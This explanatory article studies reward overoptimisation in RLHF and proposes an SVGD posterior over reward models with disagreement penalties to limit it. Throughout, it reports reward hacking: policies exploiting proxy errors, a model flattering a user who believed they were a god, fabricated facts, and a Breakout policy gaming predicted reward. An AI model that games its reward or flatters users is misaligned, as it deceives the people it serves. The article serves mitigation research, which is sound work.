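# Stein variational gradient descent as a posterior over reward models: can it limit reward overoptimisation?

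## What is reward overoptimisation, and why keep more than one reward model?

Reward overoptimisation happens when a language model is trained to score well on a learned measure of quality and, past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls. The learned measure is a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. It is fitted to human or AI judgements of which of two responses is better. A finite set of judgements leaves errors in the reward model, and hard training against it tends to produce responses that score well because of those errors. One proposed defence is to keep many reward models instead of one, spread them out with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), and lower the reward wherever they disagree.

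### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most people struggle to write down what makes an answer good but can say fairly easily which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model further to produce responses that earn more reward. Researchers call this language model the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, because it defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

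Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

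$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

over $N$ comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one.

Two common ways to optimise against the finished reward model are policy-gradient training and best-of-n sampling. In policy-gradient training, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The best-known algorithm of this type is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's parameters.

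Both methods move the output away from that of the reference model, the model before optimisation. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. Policy-gradient training usually includes a charge for it, the KL penalty, so that the quantity the policy maximises is

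$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with $\beta$ setting the price of moving away. Best-of-n sampling needs no such term, because n itself limits the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 256, the formula gives about 4.5 nats. Early work treated it as exact, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an upper bound.

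### The gold-reward experiments

Practitioners had run into overoptimisation many times before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it required new human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO and by best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

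That gives two curves for each run. The proxy reward goes on climbing. The gold reward climbs with it for a while, flattens, and then declines. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, the gold curves fit two simple forms:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

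Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce it (these $\beta$s are unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. On the fitted curves, best-of-n returns to its starting quality at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at roughly seven times. The reinforcement learning form cannot be right very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the outcome of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

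Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data were less prone to overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold reward, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

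Most of the runs did not use the KL penalty. Adding it made the gold reward settle earlier in training. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. It therefore worked like early stopping, in that it could keep a policy from going far past the peak in gold reward but did not raise that peak. Gao and his co-authors warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

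Random noise in the proxy can slow the rise in gold reward without making it fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every point gained on the proxy would be real, and the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy. A fall requires another kind of error, and Gao and colleagues expected most of it to arise when the policy produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the cause by experiment. Their design also excludes another possible problem, the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

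### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it after instruction tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which often need no learned reward. Learned reward models are still used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, and in 2026 the KL penalty was still the most popular way to limit optimisation against them.

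Errors in learned rewards still reach products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score responses containing the creature words above responses to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also grew in training samples that did not use the personality's prompt. A more serious case was the excessive flattery of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Lambert recounts how the model endorsed a user's belief that they were a god, and notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive.

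The most useful recent controlled measurement comes from Wang and colleagues (October 2026). They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of similar size, and used the average of two reward models of about 8 billion parameters as the gold reward. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. But the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a looser penalty showed a clearer decline. The plateau fits the older finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, so it gives little reason to think the reward models themselves had become safe to optimise.

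Reward models with the same average accuracy can also produce policies that fail in different ways. Wang and colleagues trained two proxies, one built on the Qwen model family and one on Llama, on the same pool of comparisons, and both reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. Those trained against the Llama proxy left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Held-out accuracy didn't reveal either problem, but comparing the two proxies on the policies' own outputs might have shown that something was wrong.

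More data reduces overoptimisation, as it did in 2022. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of training pairs from 5,000 to 80,000, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward fell from 42% to 17% under best-of-64 sampling. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole RLHF cycle four times with small models. In the first round, gold reward dropped below its starting level once KL passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL. The improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant they tried.

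Changing the form of the reward does not remove the problem either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar degradation in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biases graders that score responses against a written rubric, making them favour certain wording or self-praise, and finds that the proxy reward rises while the unbiased reward stalls or drops. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that the effect of the proxy's error grows exponentially as the KL penalty loosens. A developer who wants large gains from a reward model therefore has to consider how large its errors are and where they occur.

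### What a single reward model leaves out

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels. Annotators disagree with one another, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so some pairs would get divided votes no matter how many people judged them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more comparisons of the right kind would reduce it.

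The Bradley–Terry model already has room for the first kind, since a predicted probability of 50% describes a pair on which annotators are evenly split. A network can go further and predict the spread of the scores as well as their average, as Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, arranged for theirs. Neither device deals with missing data. For overoptimisation the missing data looks like the more serious problem: the labels in the 2022 gold-reward experiments contained no noise whatever, since the higher gold score always won, and the policies overoptimised all the same. (Too little data was not the only possible culprit there. Most of the proxies were also far smaller than the gold model and may have lacked the capacity to copy it.)

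We can't measure epistemic uncertainty from one fitted model, because minimising the loss selects a single setting of the parameters and discards every other setting that would have explained the comparisons about as well. In the length example, suppose that no answer in the data runs past 500 words and that longer answers always won. One reward function keeps rising with length, while another rises up to 500 words and is flat from there on. Both have the same loss. Training returns one of them, and it scores a 2,000-word answer with a single number, just as it does a 300-word answer, with no sign that the first score is a guess. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard network as putting all its probability on one point.

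Comparing the two functions reveals the guess, because they agree at 300 words and disagree at 2,000. Several models can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which a single model mixes together. If ten reward models each give a pair 50%, the data support a real split of opinion. If five give 90% and five give 10%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree about something that more data could settle. Lou and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among three separately trained models. This only works if the models differ where the data run out. Ten models that extrapolate length in the same direction would agree at 2,000 words and give no warning.

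The proposal is to use SVGD to train a set of reward models that together approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over reward models given the comparisons and a prior. Each reward model in the set is a complete setting of the trainable parameters and is called a particle. SVGD updates all the particles together. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes, for a related class of models, an update in which one part pulls particles towards parameters with high posterior probability and another pushes neighbouring particles apart so that they do not collapse into a single solution. While the policy trains, its reward is reduced by a penalty that grows with the particles' disagreement. If the policy starts to produce outputs unlike any in the comparisons, its reward should then fall, whereas a single reward model might have continued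 to give high rewards.

Parts of this idea have support, but using SVGD over reward models to limit overoptimisation has hardly been tested. Coste, Anwar and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) for sets of reward models trained separately, with nothing pushing them apart. *RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compares four ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, but SVGD is not one of them. *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses SVGD in RLHF, but its particles are policies, not reward models.

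## What does a posterior over reward models contain, and what do preferences leave undecided?

The posterior over reward models has a high density at settings $\theta$ of the parameters that were plausible before anyone collected comparisons and that also make the annotators' choices likely. Write $\Delta_i(\theta) = r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)$ for the lead that the reward model gives to the preferred response in comparison $i$. If the choices are independent given the reward model, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior $p(\theta)$ by one Bradley–Terry probability for each comparison in the dataset $D$:

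$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(\Delta_i(\theta))}{p(D)}$$

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses a posterior of this form to choose which questions to ask a person whose preferences a robot has to learn. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or the labels are biased, the posterior will be wrong too. A later section covers this problem.

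The denominator $p(D)$ is the integral of the numerator over all parameter settings, which nobody can compute for a large network. Fortunately it does not depend on $\theta$, so it becomes a constant in the logarithm and vanishes from the gradient:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \log p(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i(\theta)) + \text{const}$$

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(\theta \mid D) = \nabla_\theta \log p(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-\Delta_i(\theta))\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

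The second line follows because the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta_i)$ is the probability the reward model gave to the response the annotator rejected. It is 0.05 when the model scores the chosen response three points above the rejected one and 0.95 when it scores it three points below, so choices to which the model gave a low probability move the parameters most.

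The likelihood term is a sum over comparisons, whereas the usual training loss is an average. Adding the log prior to the negative average loss therefore gives 80,000 comparisons the combined weight of one, which makes the posterior far too wide.

### The prior on a fine-tuned network

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model with weights $\theta_0$. The simplest prior that uses this fact is a normal distribution around those weights:

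$$\log p(\theta) = -\frac{\lVert \theta-\theta_0 \rVert^2}{2s^2} + \text{const}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p(\theta) = -\frac{\theta-\theta_0}{s^2}$$

The prior's gradient pulls each parameter towards its pretrained value, and a small $s$ encodes the assumption that a good reward model lies close to the pretrained network. Ordinary weight decay pulls parameters towards zero. When all the weights are trainable, this corresponds to a prior whose most probable network has every weight at zero and so has no language ability. Zero is the right centre for a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank weights trained on top of a frozen network, because setting the adapter to zero leaves the pretrained network unchanged. The layer that turns the network's final features into a score has no pretrained value, so it needs its own prior.

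The choice of $s$ matters a lot because most of the posterior's width comes from the prior. Near any given setting of the parameters, one comparison constrains them in at most one direction, so 80,000 comparisons leave at least 99.99% of the directions in a billion-parameter network about as uncertain as they were before.

Much of that uncertainty is harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the network's parameters but leaves every reward the same. Ellis and colleagues note that many parameter settings can give the same reward, so choosing questions to tell them apart can waste effort. For overoptimisation, the relevant uncertainty is in the rewards for responses the policy might produce.

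### Offsets and scale

Even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the reward completely. Adding any function of the prompt, $C(x)$, to the reward leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because $C(x)$ cancels in $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, proves this invariance and concludes that a reward model's scores are not absolute measurements.

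Raw scores can therefore differ even when particles predict the same preferences. For example, one particle might score two responses to the same prompt 2 and 1, while another scores them 7 and 6. Both predict that 73% of annotators will prefer the first response, although their scores are five points apart. Subtracting each particle's score for the second response from both of its scores gives 1 and 0 for both particles.

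Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that these offsets make the minimum or median across reward models meaningless. In the example, the minimum always comes from the particle with the lower offset, and the other one might as well not exist. The mean is safe, since an offset shared by all responses to a prompt does not affect which of them the policy should prefer. The variance is partly meaningless. If $\tilde r_k$ is the centred reward of particle $k$ and $C_k$ its offset, then across particles

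$$\mathrm{Var}[r_k(x,y)] = \mathrm{Var}[\tilde r_k(x,y)] + \mathrm{Var}[C_k(x)] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\tilde r_k(x,y),\, C_k(x)]$$

The middle term is the same for every response to a prompt, but the covariance varies between responses. A penalty on the raw variance can therefore favour one response over another for reasons unrelated to the comparisons.

The remedy is to centre the rewards before comparing particles, for example on a reference response:

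$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) centres rewards before applying a non-linear function to them, because the result would otherwise depend on the arbitrary offset. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it is an estimate of the 85th percentile of the rewards, based on 64 responses to each prompt sampled from the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, which fixes the offsets on the training prompts but only indirectly on others. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres each ensemble member's rewards prompt by prompt before taking the minimum.

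Centring makes uncertainty relative to the reference response. By construction, all particles assign that response the same reward, so any real uncertainty about it appears in the rewards of all the other responses. A strange reference would make ordinary responses look risky, so it is better to use an ordinary reference that resembles the responses in the comparisons.

The likelihood does depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward turns a one-point lead into a two-point lead and raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. How consistently annotators choose therefore determines the scale, but only if the noise level is fixed. If the model includes a temperature $\tau$, so that the probability is $\sigma(\Delta/\tau)$, doubling both the rewards and $\tau$ leaves the probability unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) deals with this by requiring the weights on its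 reward dimensions to sum to one, inferring the temperature alongside them and then averaging over the temperature.

When labels are noiseless, a reward function may order every pair correctly. Scaling that function up always increases the likelihood, so only the prior limits its size. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, add that the usual labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference in the same way, which makes the reward model's confidence less reliable.

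Particles that differ only in scale rank all responses identically, but their centred rewards differ more as responses get further from the reference. With a fixed KL penalty, this disagreement affects how far the policy should move, but not which response is better. A developer can remove it by dividing each particle's centred rewards by their standard deviation on a common set of responses, though this risks inflating the rewards of a particle whose rewards for those responses are nearly equal.

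### Quality and flattery: an example

Comparisons can also leave gaps that more data of the right kind would fill. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned rewards are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. A small example, which later sections use again, shows what happens to a feature that the comparisons barely touch. Let the reward be

$$r(x,y) = \theta_1 \cdot \text{quality} + \theta_2 \cdot \text{flattery}$$

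with independent normal priors on $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a temperature fixed at 1. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons. The two responses in each pair differ by one unit of quality but by only 0.035 units of flattery, and the better response is the more flattering one half the time. Annotators pick the better response in about 73% of pairs, which implies that $\theta_1$ is close to 1.

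Differentiating the log-posterior a second time shows how much the data have to say about each weight. For a reward that is linear in features $\phi$, with $d_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)$, $p_i = \sigma(\Delta_i)$ and prior covariance $S$, the negative second derivative is

$$\Lambda = S^{-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

The sum is the information matrix, and the inverse of $\Lambda$ approximates the posterior covariance. A comparison adds information about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. It adds more when the outcome is hard to predict, because the information is weighted by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when one response has a 99% chance of being preferred. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) accordingly recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

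Here $p(1-p)$ is about 0.197, and the balance between more and less flattering winners makes the off-diagonal entries zero:

$$\Lambda \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 197 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0012 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 198 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.24 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard deviation of $\theta_1$ drops from 1 to $1/\sqrt{198} = 0.07$, but that of $\theta_2$ only drops to $1/\sqrt{1.24} = 0.9$. Suppose the little evidence about flattery happens to favour it, so the posterior mean of $\theta_2$ is 0.3. Maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior, would then put $\theta_2$ at about 1.5, with a standard error of 2. A developer who kept only that estimate would have a reward model that gives more reward for a unit of flattery than for a unit of quality, based on almost no evidence.

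The posterior is much wider for flattery than for quality because the preferences provide less evidence about flattery. Relative to a reference response, one extra unit of quality adds 1.0 ± 0.07 to the reward, while three extra units of flattery add 0.9 ± 2.7. The average gains are nearly equal, and the next section calculates how much flattery a policy should produce when disagreement between reward models is penalised.

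Collecting more of the same data would reduce the uncertainty about $\theta_2$ only slowly. Bringing its standard deviation down to 0.1 would take about 410,000 such comparisons, but only 400 to 500 if the responses differed by one unit of flattery and not at all in quality. If the better response were always one unit higher in both quality and flattery, the data would determine the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ but leave the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ with its full prior spread.

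Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general result of this kind for linear rewards. Their bound on the error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but it weights errors by the average squared feature differences in the data. In the example, a squared error in $\theta_2$ would get about a thousandth of the weight of the same squared error in $\theta_1$. They also construct cases in which the policy that simply maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A policy that discounts responses poorly represented in the data does approach the best one, given an assumption about what the data cover.

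Real datasets have gaps similar in size to the example's flattery difference of 0.035. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the "connectivity" between training and test comparisons as the smallest possible ratio of two reward functions' mean squared disagreement on the training pairs to that on the test pairs. For linear rewards, this is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the two sets of feature differences. If test pairs in the example differed independently by one unit in each feature, connectivity would be 0.0012.

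Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward heads on frozen features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them on general instruction-following comparisons. Connectivity ranged from 0.00009 to 0.0015 across the datasets. Heads trained on the two safety-focused datasets, which had the lowest connectivity, reached accuracies of 74% and 75%, compared with 78% and 82% for the other two. Four datasets are too few to establish a firm relationship between connectivity and accuracy, and connectivity describes only the worst-covered direction among thousands. But it cannot be higher for a richer class of reward functions, so training the whole network would not raise it.

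### An early posterior over deep reward functions

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) applies this kind of posterior to Atari games, and describes its method as the first deep Bayesian method of its type to scale to complex tasks with visual input. Earlier Bayesian methods inferred rewards from demonstrations alone and had to solve the whole game for each candidate reward, which would have taken more than ten hours per sample. Using preferences between demonstrations avoids that step, because computing the likelihood only requires summing the predicted rewards along each demonstration and comparing the totals.

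They first trained a network on the preferences and then froze everything except the 65 weights of its last layer. They sampled those weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step adds a little normal noise to the current weights and rescales them so that their absolute values sum to one, which fixes the scale. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. With a uniform prior, 100,000 steps took a few minutes on a laptop.

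The data for each of five games were 12 mediocre demonstrations and a preference label for each of their 66 pairs. The differences between 12 demonstrations span at most 11 directions, so the prior must have determined the posterior in most of its 65 dimensions. Policies trained on the posterior's mean reward still beat the best demonstration in four of the five games.

The result most relevant to overoptimisation comes from Breakout, a game in which the player uses a ball to knock out bricks. Brown and Niekum tested a policy that never releases the ball, so it scores nothing but can collect small predicted rewards for almost 100,000 frames. Its average predicted return was far above any other policy's, but its 5th percentile across the posterior samples was the lowest. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) repeated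 the test with better features and 200,000 samples, and their result was less reassuring.

| Breakout policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum: trained on the most probable reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Brown and Niekum: never releases the ball | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |
| Brown and colleagues: trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
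| Brown and colleagues: never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Same, after two more ranked demonstrations: trained on the most probable reward | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
| Same, after two more ranked demonstrations: never releases the ball | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

In the 2020 experiment, the 5th percentile was much lower for the excellent policy than for the useless one. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so none showed whether hitting the upper bricks was good. Disagreement was high because the behaviour was new, but new behaviour can be better as well as worse. Adding one game from each policy to the ranked demonstrations corrected both estimates.

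Both studies could run long random walks because the frozen features let them compute each demonstration's feature totals once and reuse them. If every layer could change, each step would require running all the demonstrations through the network again. Freezing the features also narrows the posterior, since its samples can differ only in how they weight the features, not in which features the network detects.

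## How does disagreement become a conservative reward?

Policy training needs one reward for each response, so a developer who keeps n particles has to combine n scores into one. Let $r_k$ be the score from particle $k$, centred on a reference response as in the last section, and let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the n scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules, called mean optimisation, worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO):

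$$R_{\text{mean}} = \hat\mu, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = \hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2$$

The mean reward across particles isn't conservative. If one particle in ten overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 1 point, and the policy can exploit that.

Taking the lowest reward across particles avoids overrating a response as long as at least one particle doesn't overrate it. This rule has no coefficient to tune, but it gets stricter as particles are added. For normally distributed scores, the expected minimum is about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with five particles, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* applies the rule to an ensemble of policies, without separate reward models. Each policy's reward for a response depends on how far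 it has raised the response's log-probability above the reference model's.

In UWO, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

### An adversary who pays for pessimism

Hahami and colleagues derive a fourth rule that contains the other three. Let $p$ be the posterior distribution of the reward for one response. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between them:

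$$R_{\text{ent}} = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to $Q(r)$, with a multiplier $\nu$ that keeps the total probability at one:

$$r + \beta\big(\log Q(r) + 1 - \log p(r)\big) - \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary therefore shifts probability towards low rewards. Since $\log(Q^*/p) = -r/\beta - \log C$, the KL cost is $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta\log C$. Adding the expected reward cancels the first term and leaves

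$$R_{\text{ent}} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big)$$

This is the entropic risk measure from financial mathematics. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move away from $p$, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. In between, a series expansion gives

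$$R_{\text{ent}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, which is negative when a minority of particles score a response much lower than the rest. If $p$ is normal, every term after the variance is zero, so UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ is exact. Otherwise it is an approximation, which can be poor.

Suppose eight particles score a response 3 and two score it −1. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1, and the sample variance is 2.84.

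| $\beta$ | Entropic reward | Gaussian form, $\hat\mu - \hat\sigma^2/2\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 93% |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.5 | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$, the adversary lowers the expected reward to −0.73 and incurs a penalty of 1.27, for a total of 0.54. The Gaussian form gives a slightly higher value because it ignores the skew. At $\beta = 0.25$, the Gaussian form gives −3.5, which is well below every particle's score, so no reweighting of the ten particles could produce it. For these scores, the Gaussian form drops below the lowest particle score when $\beta$ is less than about 0.44. Including the third term doesn't fix the approximation, and it makes the result negative even at $\beta = 1$.

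Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about skew. With few particles, the entropic formula's estimate is too high on average, and a single low score can dominate it when $\beta$ is small. A simple safeguard would be to use the Gaussian form but never let the reward fall below the lowest score.

The coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy is also written $\beta$, and Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity. This removes the need to tune $\lambda$, but the derivation doesn't require the two to be equal. One limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, and the other limits how far the adversary moves from the posterior. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in many of its PPO runs, which would make $\lambda$ equal to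 50, while the $\lambda$ that worked best for best-of-n sampling was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for inaccurate variances.

### Bayesian averaging does not imply caution

A posterior over reward models does not by itself make the reward conservative, because a policy that maximises expected reward under the posterior uses the particles' mean reward, however much they disagree.

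Another Bayesian approach even raises the reward for uncertainty. It treats policy training as inference: the reference model is a prior over responses, and the trained policy is the posterior given that the response is "optimal". The probability that a response is optimal is set to $e^{r/\beta}$, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. When the reward is known exactly, this gives the usual solution to KL-penalised training, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. When the reward is uncertain, Hahami and colleagues average the probability over the posterior, and the effective reward becomes

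$$R_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] \;\ge\; \mu$$

In the ten-particle example this gives 2.78 at $\beta = 1$, compared with a mean of 2.2. For a normal posterior it gives $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the pessimistic reward with the sign of the variance term reversed. A policy trained this way would favour the responses on which its reward models disagree most.

Research on control has found the same effect when the environment's behaviour is uncertain. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) describes the policy obtained by this kind of inference as risk-seeking. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) attributes the difference to the order of operations. The optimistic objective exponentiates each possible return and then averages, whereas that paper's own method first computes each policy's expected return.

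A conservative reward therefore needs further justification. The developer might care more about avoiding a bad policy than about finding a slightly better one, or might not trust the posterior. Both reasons seem reasonable for language models, but neither follows from Bayes' rule.

### How much flattery should the policy produce?

In the last section's example, the comparisons left the weight on flattery with a posterior mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.9. A response with $f$ more units of flattery than the reference, and the same quality, has a mean reward of $0.3f$ and a variance of $\sigma^2 f^2$. Under UWO its reward is

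$$R_{\text{UWO}}(f) = 0.3f - \lambda\sigma^2 f^2, \qquad f^* = \frac{0.3}{2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best amount of flattery is $0.3/\sigma^2$, or 0.37 units. Beyond 0.74 units the response scores worse than the reference, and at three units its reward is −2.7. A single reward model with a weight of 0.3 has no such limit, since each extra unit adds 0.3 to the reward. Averaging the particles without a penalty also rewards flattery without limit.

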